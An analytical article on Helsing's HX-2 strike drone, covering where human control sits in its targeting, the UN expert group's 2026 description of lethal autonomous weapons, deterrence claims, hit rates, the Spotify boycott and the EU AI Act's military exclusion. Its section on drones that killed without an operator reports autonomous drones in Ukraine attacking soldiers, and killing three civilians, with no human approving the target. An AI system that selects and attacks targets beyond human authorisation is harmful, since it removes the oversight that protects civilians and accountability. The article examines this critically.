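# Helsing and the European debate on regulating autonomous weapons

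## Helsing's strike drone and the point at which a human decides

Helsing is a defence company in Munich that sells AI-guided strike drones and battlefield software to European armed forces and to Ukraine. A strike drone, also called a loitering munition, flies to an area, finds a target and destroys itself in hitting it. Helsing was founded in 2021, and its co-founders include Niklas Köhler and Gundbert Scherf, who are now co-chief executives. Scherf advised Defence Minister Ursula von der Leyen on procurement from 2014 to 2016, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands Europe‑Only NATO Armaments for the Eastern Front*. The company started out in software. "Defence has become a software problem", Helsing writes on its website, where it describes its business as getting more out of existing military hardware. For the HF-1, an early strike drone, Helsing supplied the software and a Ukrainian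 firm the hardware. Ukraine had received 1,950 HF-1s by July 2025, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. Helsing moved to building the whole weapon with the HX-2, which it unveiled in December 2024 (Helsing, 2024).

Private investors pay for much of this expansion. In October 2026, Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie* described Helsing as a company that develops weapons before any state has ordered them. The OECD's *Helsing Raises $1.8 Billion to Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* summarises its July 2026 funding round, which valued the company at $18 billion. State orders have followed. On 25 February 2026 (Fiorenza, 2026, *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*), the budget committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the purchase of the HX-2 and of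 the Virtus, a rival drone from Stark Defence. The initial order is worth €540 million for the two companies together, and the German brigade in Lithuania is to get the drones first, according to *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) by the news agency dpa. Monroy's *German drones in Lithuania could collide with international law* (2026) reports that the brigade tested about 100 drones of the two types in November 2026, some 20 kilometres from the border with Belarus, with plaster in place of the warheads.

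### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe human control of such weapons in terms of a "loop", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene, either because the design does not allow it or because the data connection has failed.

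If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. A weapon with a human on the loop therefore still counts as an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without further human action. The US Department of Defense draws the line in much the same place. Under its directive, cited by Sari (2026) in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a weapon is "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

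### An HX-2 mission, step by step

Köhler set out the sequence of a mission to journalists, and UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* carries the account.

| Step | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Target report | Receives coordinates and a description, such as a main battle tank in position | Köhler names no particular human role; any reconnaissance source will do |
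| Launch | Takes off | Gives the launch command |
| Flight | Flies itself to the target area | Need not steer |
| Search | Locates the reported target by itself | Need not search |
| Confirmation | Has a located target but has not yet attacked it | Confirms that this is the target to engage |
| Attack | Dives and steers itself onto the target | Need not steer |

The operator therefore acts twice, at launch and at confirmation. Between the two, the drone compares images from a downward-facing camera with a stored map so that it can find its way when an enemy jams satellite navigation. In the target area, recognition software detects and classifies objects and looks for one that matches the reported place and type of vehicle. The software thus identifies the specific object, and the confirmation step exists so that a person can check the result.

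The operator has little left to do after confirmation. Köhler said the last three seconds determine whether the drone hits, because it has to correct for wind, its own speed and the target's movement within milliseconds. Calibre Defence gives a top speed of 220 kilometres an hour in the final approach, at which the drone would cover about 180 metres in those three seconds. Köhler's account leaves open whether the operator can still call off the dive.

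Some of the improvements Köhler has in mind would lengthen the time between the operator's confirmation and impact. If a tank crew throws up smoke, a future version of the drone might break off, wait for the smoke to clear and attack again. The vehicle it then attacks might not be the one the operator approved. Köhler did not say whether the drone would request confirmation again.

### Helsing's statements about control

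Helsing and its managers have described the human role in several ways. At the launch in December 2024, Scherf promised autonomy "while retaining full human control and oversight". New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone* reported, citing the company, that the HX-2 can seek out, re-identify and engage targets without a signal, and that an operator always remains in control of "critical decisions". In July 2025, according to Calibre Defence's account of a company press day, Helsing could technically hand the decision to attack to the AI but left it to humans for ethical reasons, in keeping with the demand of Western armed forces for a human in the loop. Köhler's briefing describes the HX-2 as a precision weapon with an "operator on the loop". Scherf told *Der Spiegel* that "no machine in our system makes any decision".

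An attack cannot be both "in the loop" and "on the loop", although one drone could have a setting for each. The sequence Köhler described is in the loop by the usual definition, because the drone attacks only after the operator confirms. Perhaps he used "on the loop" loosely to mean that nobody has to fly the drone, since the phrase comes up in a comparison with the piloted drones common in Ukraine. But the same comparison describes drones like the HX-2 as completing missions "even without human input", which is a stronger claim than that they need no pilot.

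A drone can have human approval for an attack and still carry it out without a signal if the connection fails after the operator has confirmed the target. Onboard tracking then completes the approved attack, and Calibre Defence describes a function of just this kind. The word "re-identify" also fits this reading, because it implies that the target was identified earlier. "Seek out" fits less well, because if a drone searches without a signal, finds a vehicle and attacks it, nobody has confirmed that vehicle as a target and the only human decision behind the attack is the launch.

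Scherf's statement is true only if "decision" means the decision to attack and the drone never attacks without confirmation. If "decision" also includes identifying the target, Köhler's own account contradicts the statement, because the software judges which object in the area is the reported one. Scherf told *Der Spiegel* that AI merely automates reconnaissance and spares soldiers from going through footage frame by frame. That describes image-analysis software fairly but leaves out much of what the HX-2 does.

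### One tank, three missions

On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems against which the HX-2 can be measured. The Group of Governmental Experts drafts text on such weapons for the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and its description is not binding. In paragraph 25 of its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the group describes such a system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reproduces the wording.

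Two points of interpretation matter for the HX-2. Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair put on record that the words "is capable of" govern the whole sentence, so neither a system's purpose nor its primary function counts. He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he limited it to targets that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The exception does not apply if people set only a category and the system picks objects within it.

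Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a tank at the edge of a wood 40 kilometres away, and an operator launches an HX-2 against it. Even at top speed, the flight takes eleven minutes. By then the tank may have driven off, and a different tank or an armoured ambulance may have stopped in the same spot.

*The operator confirms.* The drone finds a vehicle, and the operator looks at it and approves or refuses the attack. Because a person intervenes after identification and decides on the particular target, the attack as carried out does not match the UN description. The drone itself still might, because on the chair's reading the description covers what a system can do, regardless of how its crew used it. A delivered HX-2 fits the description if its software can run the same mission with the confirmation step switched off, even if operators confirm every target, but not if the software makes an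 attack impossible without confirmation. Helsing has said that it could technically hand the decision to the AI, but this does not show that the drones it has delivered can already attack without confirmation.

If the operator only watches, the drone finds a vehicle and attacks it unless the operator intervenes in time. Identification, selection and attack all happen without a human act, so this case fits the description. The exception for specific targets could still apply, since the operator launched the drone against one reported tank, but that depends on how precisely the report identifies the tank. If there is only one tank at the coordinates and it has not moved, one can fairly say that a person chose it. If there are two, the drone picks one of them, and the person has in effect chosen a category. Sari draws the same distinction when he asks when someone has to verify a target. If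 the operator has preselected the target, it must be verified before launch. If the operator has given the system only a category to search for, verification cannot be completed until the system has found an actual object.

*The link fails before confirmation.* Jamming or a fault has broken the drone's data connection to its operator. If the drone then gives up the attack, the human stays in the loop, but the drone is wasted. If it attacks, the human is out of the loop. Only the exception for specific targets could then keep the weapon outside the UN description, and the exception would rest entirely on a judgement made at launch, at least eleven minutes earlier. Ireland objected to this feature of the text on 31 August 2026, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate argued that the operator's assessment of the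 target degrades the longer a system operates in space and time, and that the exception could therefore become a loophole. The example supports her argument, because only a set of coordinates and the words "main battle tank" connect the attack with the chosen tank, and both would fit any other tank that stopped there.

A link that fails after confirmation raises much less difficulty, because a person has seen and approved the object and the drone only has to keep track of it. Monroy writes that the status of the German drones under the UN description depends on how independently they act in the final phase. For the HX-2, the moment just before that phase seems more important, because the final dive is automatic in all three missions, which differ in whether anyone approved the object first.

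### What is not public

None of Helsing's public statements quoted here specifies what the HX-2 does if the link fails before confirmation. It might circle until the connection returns, abandon the mission, or attack the best match for the report. Monroy notes reports that it can recognise and engage targets after losing its connection, but these do not distinguish between losing it before confirmation and after. It is also unclear who decides what the drone does. Helsing might fix the behaviour in the software, the Bundeswehr (the German armed forces) might specify it for its own version, or an operator might set it before each launch, in which case drones in Ukraine and Lithuania could behave differently. This matters because a legal opinion for the Bundestag has already questioned whether automated target selection without human intervention can be lawful at present.

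The quality of the confirmation is nearly as unclear. Köhler told journalists that calibrating such a drone to fly accurately to its target takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, for which Helsing relies heavily on simulation. That figure doesn't measure how often the software mistakes one kind of vehicle for another, or how long an operator gets to look at the picture. The number of drones per operator also matters, because Helsing advertises swarms of HX-2s controlled by a single person. On its ethics page, Helsing concedes that how well a human scrutinises an AI depends strongly on mental workload, fatigue, interface design and how reliable the AI seems. An operator who has seen the software identify the last thirty tanks correctly, and who has several drones waiting, is formally in the loop but may be checking very little.

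### Clarity and the earlier decision

Some of the target selection can happen before the drone takes off. On 11 November 2026 Helsing introduced Clarity, a software platform that assembles a picture of the battlefield from drones, satellites, other sensors, written reports and public sources. According to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026), hundreds of specialised AI agents work through the material in parallel. The system maps what may be enemy equipment and positions, links each assessment to its evidence and prepares the data for a suitable weapon. Helsing says an operator checks the evidence, decides whether to engage each item and must approve every transfer to a weapon. The company named no military customer and no date for entry into service, although Monroy, writing two weeks later about the trials in Lithuania, cited Clarity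 as an example of the software that assigns targets to the drones.

Clarity does not fire anything, and Sari's paper distinguishes this kind of decision-support software from weapons. The UN wording may make that distinction less clear. A draft from December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final text requires only that they operate together. According to EJIL: Talk!, this could cover parts of a sensor and targeting network that are not themselves weapons. The chair thought the change did not affect the meaning.

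If an army uses Clarity and the HX-2 together as Helsing describes them, a person approves the target twice, once before the data reach the drone and once before the drone dives. The first approval happens at a workstation, with the evidence at hand. The second requires a working link to a drone that may be up to 100 kilometres away, over ground where the enemy is trying to jam that link.

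## Helsing's argument from deterrence and the campaigns against the company

Helsing says that Europe needs large numbers of AI-guided drones to keep Russia from attacking. Its founders have made parts of this case in a December 2024 press release and at a 2025 media day in Munich, which Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* describes. Together, these statements form an argument with five premises.

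1. *Russia threatens Europe.* Scherf says that Europe's democracies are under attack, and that the founders already believed this in 2020.
2. *Europe cannot build conventional arms fast enough.* Manufacturers already work two or three shifts, according to Scherf, but the parts are complex and production is hard to expand.
3. *Simple drones in large numbers can stop an invasion.* Scherf calls the combination of software and simplified hardware "autonomous mass". Köhler says that HX-2s along a border could serve as a "counter invasion shield" against land forces.
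4. *Jamming makes AI on board necessary.* Scherf says electronic warfare threatened to take away the ability to act, and that the HX-2 gives it back to operators.
5. *Democracies should hold this technology themselves.* Restraint without the ability to act is "nothing more than weakness", in Scherf's words.

Helsing's argument relies on deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack would fail. Deterrence by punishment means threatening retaliation, for example with nuclear weapons. For denial to work, the Russian general staff would have to believe that there are enough drones, that they would hit tanks, and that jamming would not stop them.

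### The threat and the factories

Co-founder Torsten Reil cites Russia's tanks as evidence of the threat. He told the journalists in Munich that Russia builds or refurbishes about 1,500 a year and stores most of them, and that Europe has to assume President Putin means to use them, probably not in Ukraine. NATO officials warn that Russia could mount a large-scale assault on allied territory as early as 2029, according to *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Moscow denies aggressive intentions and accuses the alliance of stoking tensions by expanding. The stored tanks are evidence of Russia's capability, and Reil himself presents its intention to use them as an assumption. That is enough to justify some preparation, since a defence can be worth having even if an attack is unlikely, but it does not establish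 how much preparation Europe needs or which weapons.

Helsing's factory in southern Germany was making more than 450 HX-2s a month in 2025 and had room for 1,000. A second factory could bring the total to about 2,500, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025). The Bundeswehr planned to buy 4,350 for €267.7 million, together with simulators and training equipment, according to a tender seen by POLITICO, whose article appears in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). That is about €61,500 per drone, including the simulators and training equipment, which is much less than the price of a tank.

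Whether 4,350 drones would be enough depends on how quickly a war would use them up. RUSI's *German Military Targets 8,300 Drone Systems, Lagging NATO Allies* (2025) quotes an analyst named Tollast, who said that a war on the Ukrainian scale would use up several thousand loitering munitions and quadcopters within days. His estimate counts small quadcopters together with strike drones, and Ukraine has used Helsing's drones much more slowly. By July 2025 its forces had used several hundred of the 1,950 HF-1s delivered. In November 2025 some 40% of the shipments were still in stock, according to a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw and Kyiv Post summarised. The slow use may reflect badly on the HF-1, which Ukrainian critics called overpriced and ineffective. According to Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, Simon Brünjes, who is responsible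 for Helsing's drone operations in Ukraine, rejected the criticism and said that drones with Helsing software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their own cost.

Little of the shield exists yet. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm German orders cover only the drones needed for qualification, because the Bundestag allows series purchases only once a drone has qualified. The HX-2 completed its live-warhead phase at the Meppen test centre in mid-November 2026. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement office expects first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. Army plans from late 2025 provided for a first battery no earlier than 2027 and five more by 2029, the year given in NATO's warning.

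### How often the drones hit

The HX-2 rarely misses on test ranges. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, by Kohanets and Frolova, relays press accounts that the HX-2 did better than Stark's Virtus in a secret comparison at the Munster training area. It also reports that General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's most senior officer, publicly defended both drones. In a Kenyan trial, British soldiers rather than Helsing's own specialists launched 14 of the 15 HX-2s, according to Molinelli (2025) in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reported on a US Army exercise in Lithuania. The only figure for a trial with the Portuguese armed forces is one Helsing gave to Janes, cited by Rozouvan (2026) in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*.

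Accounts from the Ukrainian front vary much more. Bloomberg and POLITICO reported the least favourable, which came from inside the German defence ministry. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes a Ukrainian state video in which soldiers give a more favourable account. For *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a DW reporter watched one HX-2 mission and asked the crew about the older HF-1.

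| Drone and place | Result | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| HX-2, Munster, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Leaked results, via Kohanets and Frolova |
| HX-2 and Virtus, German tests, 2025 | Over 90% | General Breuer, via Kohanets and Frolova |
| HX-2, US Army in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and 2 near-misses with 17 drones | Axios, via UNITED24 Media |
| HX-2, Portugal, September to October 2026 | 100% | Helsing, via Rozouvan |
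| HX-2, Ukraine's 14th Regiment, 2025 | 25% able to launch | Ministry presentation, via Kyiv Post |
| HX-2, Ukraine, reported early 2026 | 5 of 14 reached the target (36%) | Ministry data, via ECCI |
| HX-2, Ukraine's 59th Brigade | About 80% of those launched | Soldiers on video, via DraftIDF |
| HF-1, Pokrovsk area | Over 50% | The unit's senior sergeant, via DW |

Helsing called conclusions from the 14 missions unreliable because only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, and added that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual. Helsing is right that the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If every launch had the same independent chance of success, five hits in 14 would fit a true rate from about 16% to 61%. But the 17 hits in 17 launches at Munster suggest a rate above roughly 82%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lower hit rate at the front.

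Sources disagree about the cause. According to POLITICO's data, most failures came from technical trouble, such as unstable video and limits in target acquisition. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* attributes the same 36% to Russian jamming. According to the presentation seen by Bloomberg, the drones also lacked the AI components for guidance and for finding targets. If so, these early missions are poor evidence about the autonomous weapon Helsing advertises, because the crews were using something closer to an ordinary remote-controlled drone. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, and a ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the document. In a statement of 19 January, Helsing (2026) replied that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and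 that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more.

On the mission that DW watched, the motor failed to start at first, the drone had difficulty connecting with the ground station, and then clouds hampered navigation until the crew gave up. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, in better weather. The senior sergeant said the HF-1 had also begun badly and had improved after Helsing acted on complaints.

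Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown often enough at the front for a fundamental assessment, and it did not answer a question in late April 2026 about the current hit rate. In October an unnamed industry source told Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. If that is true, the sample is now large enough for Helsing or Ukraine to publish a meaningful hit rate. Deterrence depends more on that rate than on results from Munster, because Russian commanders can see how the drones perform in Ukraine.

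### Jamming and the absent operator

An enemy can jam satellite navigation, the data link to the operator, or both. The HX-2's map-matching camera is meant to guide the drone when satellite navigation is lost, and the Portuguese trial tested this all the way to the target. The data link is the harder problem. Helsing advertised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" in 2024, but the Ukrainian pilot whom DW accompanied said the drone was vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most others. According to RBC-Ukraine, three of Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front had repeatedly cut Helsing drones off from their operators. However, the industry source told Janes that units praise the HX-2 for hitting targets near Donetsk, where Russia jams the Starlink satellite internet service on which other drones depend.

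Helsing's Brünjes told Ukrinform that if an HX-2 drone in Ukraine loses its link before the operator confirms a target, it returns to the last point of contact, where the operator can reassess the mission or choose another target. The reporter asked whether the drone could instead find the target and strike on its own. "Technically, yes", Brünjes answered, but Helsing was not giving Ukrainian forces that function "at this time", because the drones operate over Ukrainian territory and the company wanted them to remain under human control.

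Helsing's statements about deterrence are in tension with its statements about control, though the company does not draw this conclusion itself. If Russia jammed a strip of land ten kilometres deep in front of a tank column, HX-2s whose operators had not yet confirmed a target would turn back at the edge, and the jammer would have stopped them without shooting one down. Helsing could prevent this by letting the drones search and attack without a link, but then nobody would approve the targets. Until a target is confirmed, the resistance to jamming that makes the deterrent credible also lets the weapon act without its operator.

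The conflict is only partial, because operators might confirm targets from outside the jammed strip if a reconnaissance drone can see that far, and onboard tracking would then guide the attack drone to them. Deterrence may not require the function to be switched on, since a Russian planner who reads Brünjes's answer has to consider that it might be. But a function that a crew can switch on still matters for regulation, because the UN expert group's description depends on what a weapon can do. Brünjes's reason for leaving it off would also apply in Lithuania, where the drones would be defending friendly territory with civilians on it, though it applies less obviously to targets across the border.

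### Copies and escalation

Even if such drones work, opponents can object that rivals will copy them. Both sides already copy each other. Kohanets and Frolova describe the German drones as modelled on Russia's Lancet. Russia has put AI targeting into its own drones using a civilian Nvidia computing module that costs a few hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). European restraint would not have kept that module out of Russian hands. But technology this cheap is unlikely to give Europe a lasting lead, and Scherf's hope of an effect 10 or 100 times greater than the resources used assumes that the attacker lacks the same technology.

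A separate worry is escalation, because if drones on both sides can find and hit targets within minutes, governments have less time to learn whether an attack was ordered or a mistake. A person has to launch an HX-2, which lowers this risk, but one launched by mistake towards a military column on exercise would still be hard to explain. The drone's 100-kilometre range adds to the problem. From the training ground near Belarus where the German brigade tested it, it could reach far across the border, so Moscow may see what Helsing calls a shield as preparation for an attack. Artillery rockets raise the same suspicion, so this is a stronger argument for care in stationing the drones and announcing exercises than against having them.

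### Drones that killed without an operator

Two accounts published in 2026 describe autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine. Neither involves Helsing.

The earlier event took place near Bakhmut in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that his word is the only evidence and that current Ukrainian defence ministry rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify targets.

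On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The evidence here is better because specialists examined the wreckage. According to The Insider, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, the operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software was to pick the target itself during the last stretch, reportedly after training to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded short of the tanks. Ruberry (2026) headlines the case *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, but the software did not choose these people as targets. They died because the drone steered badly near a place its operators had decided to attack, and a badly flown piloted drone could have killed them too.

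Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, uses both cases to call for a binding treaty. He writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case "selected a target category, not a victim", and argues that no one can verify what a drone without a link saw or attacked. The Zaporizhzhia case supports his argument about unpredictability more than his argument about target selection.

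Those who put survival first cite the same war. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use "whatever means possible" and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. This prediction is plausible, but it does not show that such a country is permitted to do so. Hoskins also calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, Helsing's confirmation step protects less than the company suggests, and a treaty that required only such a step would have the same weakness.

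### Musicians, Spotify and Stop Killer Robots

Musicians began the best-known campaign against Helsing, a boycott of the streaming service Spotify. Spotify's co-founder, Daniel Ek, is Helsing's chairman. Prima Materia, the investment company he set up in 2021, was an early investor in Helsing and led a €600 million funding round in June 2025. The band Massive Attack asked to leave Spotify and wrote that fans' money and musicians' work ultimately paid for "lethal, dystopian technologies". The trio Xiu Xiu said it was leaving because of "AI war drones", and in November 2025 more than 160 Basque musicians and bands joined the boycott, as EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott* recounts.

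Some of the protest rested on the mistaken belief that Israel was using Helsing's technology in Gaza. Many people drew this conclusion after Massive Attack announced its move together with its support for a cultural boycott of Israel, although the band called the two causes separate. In Spain, activists threw red paint at an FC Barcelona shop over the club's sponsorship by Spotify, and a newspaper report on the protest described a weapons company "used by Israel". Helsing answered in September 2025 that its technology goes only to European countries for deterrence and to Ukraine for defence against Russia. Fact-checkers at the European Broadcasting Union found no evidence linking Helsing directly to operations in Israel. The nearest connection was Saab, a Swedish arms company that has invested in Helsing and has suppliers in Israel.

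That correction does not answer the musicians' main objection. Massive Attack objected to paying for lethal AI weapons at all, regardless of which countries have them. The boycott had little visible commercial effect. Spotify reported 12% more paying subscribers in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. Ek stepped down as chief executive in January 2026, which Spotify said was unrelated to the controversy.

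Stop Killer Robots, founded in 2013, is a coalition of more than 300 organisations that wants a treaty covering all autonomous weapons, whoever makes them. Its campaign is separate from the boycott. EBU Spotlight's account of the campaign against Helsing names musicians and activist groups but not the coalition, although a member organisation may have singled out Helsing. A boycott can succeed only by putting pressure on an investor, while a treaty would also bind Helsing's competitors.

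### Whether a machine may choose

The moral objection behind the treaty campaign would apply even to a drone that never missed. On this view, killing someone in war requires a person to judge that this particular human being may be killed. Recognition software only matches shapes to categories, so the people it selects die without anyone having made that judgment. The objection extends to the HX-2 because the vehicles it searches for have people inside.

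The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a related objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's decisions. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a similar argument from international criminal law, which requires intent, so a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to face prosecution. He also reports the opposing view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for the consequences and for the precautions taken beforehand.

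In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defended such weapons against Sparrow. For them the decisive question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it endangers. They think some autonomous weapons would do so, and that states have a duty to regulate how companies design and build them. Older weapons support their reply, since nobody controls an artillery shell in flight and we judge the gunners by what they knew when they fired. The lack of a link to the operator may make little moral difference if a drone is sent for only ten minutes into an open field where only tanks are moving, but it makes a great deal of difference on a road that ambulances also use.

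This defence depends on the software's error rate, which Helsing has not published. It also does not satisfy people who think a human must judge each killing, however reliable the machine. But an artillery crew firing at coordinates never sees the people it kills either, so these objectors have to explain what the crew decides that someone launching an autonomous drone does not. The most promising answer is that the crew chooses where the shell will land, while the drone's operator chooses only the area where the drone searches for a target.

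## The EU AI Act's military exclusion and the law that still applies

The EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), excludes weapons, so EU law does not settle whether a machine may choose a target. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, whose makers must test them, document how they work and ensure that people can oversee them. Neither the bans nor the duties apply to an HX-2 that Helsing sells to the Bundeswehr.

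### What the exclusion covers

*Article 2*(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the purpose of the sale or use, so a system that also has a civilian or police purpose falls under the Act. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short summary of the law, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, which is a slightly different test. An army that buys ordinary image-recognition software and uses it only to find tanks is exempt, although the software wasn't designed for war.

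The military exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so Helsing's software has the same status under the Act as software written by a defence ministry's engineers. Without this wording, the Act could apply to a weapon that a government buys from a company but not to the same weapon developed by the government itself.

The reasons for the military exclusion are in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law and guides its interpretation. One is that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Another, for military and defence purposes, is that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2022), quoted nearly the same sentence from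 a compromise text that Slovenia drafted while it chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The argument for relying on international law therefore came from the governments whose armies benefit from the exclusion. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to examine it closely.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the military exclusion. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaces paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds paragraph 13. All three changes concern civilian matters such as product safety and data protection.

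### One program, three buyers

At Enforce Tac 2026, a trade fair in Nuremberg for police and internal security agencies, Helsing exhibited a simulator for training HX-2 operators. Company spokespersons stressed the "dual use character" of many of Helsing's technologies, according to Barone (2026), in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*. Such statements can have legal weight, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's "promotional or sales materials and statements". But they do not establish that a sale took place, and Barone reports no order from a police force.

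Suppose Helsing sold three buyers the same surveillance program, which combines data from cameras, radar and underwater sensors and alerts an operator to unusual movements.

| Buyer | Purpose | Does the Act cover the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Watching for enemy forces | No, if Helsing supplies the program only for military purposes |
| Border police | Detecting people who cross the border illegally | Yes, because law enforcement and public security are not excluded purposes |
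| Operator of undersea cables | Spotting ships that might damage a cable | Yes, because the purpose is civilian |

The army's row has a condition because Helsing is selling the same program to all three. Under recital 24, a system that a company markets for both excluded and non-excluded purposes falls within the Act, and the provider should make it comply. The army may still use it for military purposes without following the Act. Helsing could try to keep the military sale outside the Act by offering the army a separate version, but neither the article nor the recital specifies how different the two versions must be.

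If Helsing sold the program only to the army, and the army later lent it to the border police, the police would have to ensure that it complied with the Act. That might be hard, since Helsing would have had no duty to prepare the necessary documents. Conversely, a navy that took over the cable operator's program and used it only for defence would be exempt, even if it modified the program.

Not every system the Act covers faces strict requirements. The Act lists certain systems for detecting people at borders as high-risk, so the police sale could trigger the heavier duties. For the cable operator, the duties depend largely on whether the program counts as a "safety component". The 2026 amendment defines this as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A program that warns of an anchor dragging towards a cable might qualify,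 but one that only records shipping traffic probably would not.

The border police case is also the easiest to dispute. A government might argue that its border force is protecting national security when it looks for saboteurs sent by a foreign state. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice and that the exclusion contravenes earlier EU case law. Vogiatzoglou explains that, under that case law, EU rules apply when a state pursues national security by imposing obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exclusion, though it would be more likely to affect border surveillance than battlefield drones, because the recital gives separate reasons for excluding defence.

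### The dispute over the exclusion

The German defence ministry (BMVg) gives practical reasons for wanting the exclusion in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the public version of the Bundeswehr's AI concept. It writes that duties to disclose information are not fully compatible with military secrecy, and that documentation and transparency duties could delay the rapid build-up of new capabilities. Project teams are therefore to decide as early as possible whether a system serves an exclusively military purpose, and to record that purpose. Finabel (2026), a body in which European armies cooperate, considers the exclusion justified by the treaties.

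Another reason for the exclusion is that the Act is an EU internal market law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights from products that might harm them. A strike drone is designed to destroy things and kill people, so it would make little sense to treat every such harm as a defect when assessing it.

Critics object to the gap this exclusion leaves. ARTICLE 19's *AI development for military national security must uphold rights* backed proposals from ECNL and argued that the Act's minimum safeguards should extend to the excluded systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Emerging technologies and the laws of war* describes a "regulation and governance gap", since no binding international law deals specifically with military AI. The European Student Think Tank's *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (2025) asks for a clearer line between military and dual-use systems. That line matters in practice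 where police and border agencies are adopting AI. According to Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, much of this AI uses infrastructure that the EU is building "away from the public eye".

The claim that international law is the better framework is only partly convincing. International humanitarian law has rules about whom an army may attack, which the AI Act lacks. But it does not require a manufacturer to keep test records or to tell its customer how often the software mistakes an ambulance for a tank. A legislator could require both. The secrecy argument is stronger against publishing such records than against keeping them, because an authority with security clearance could inspect them in confidence.

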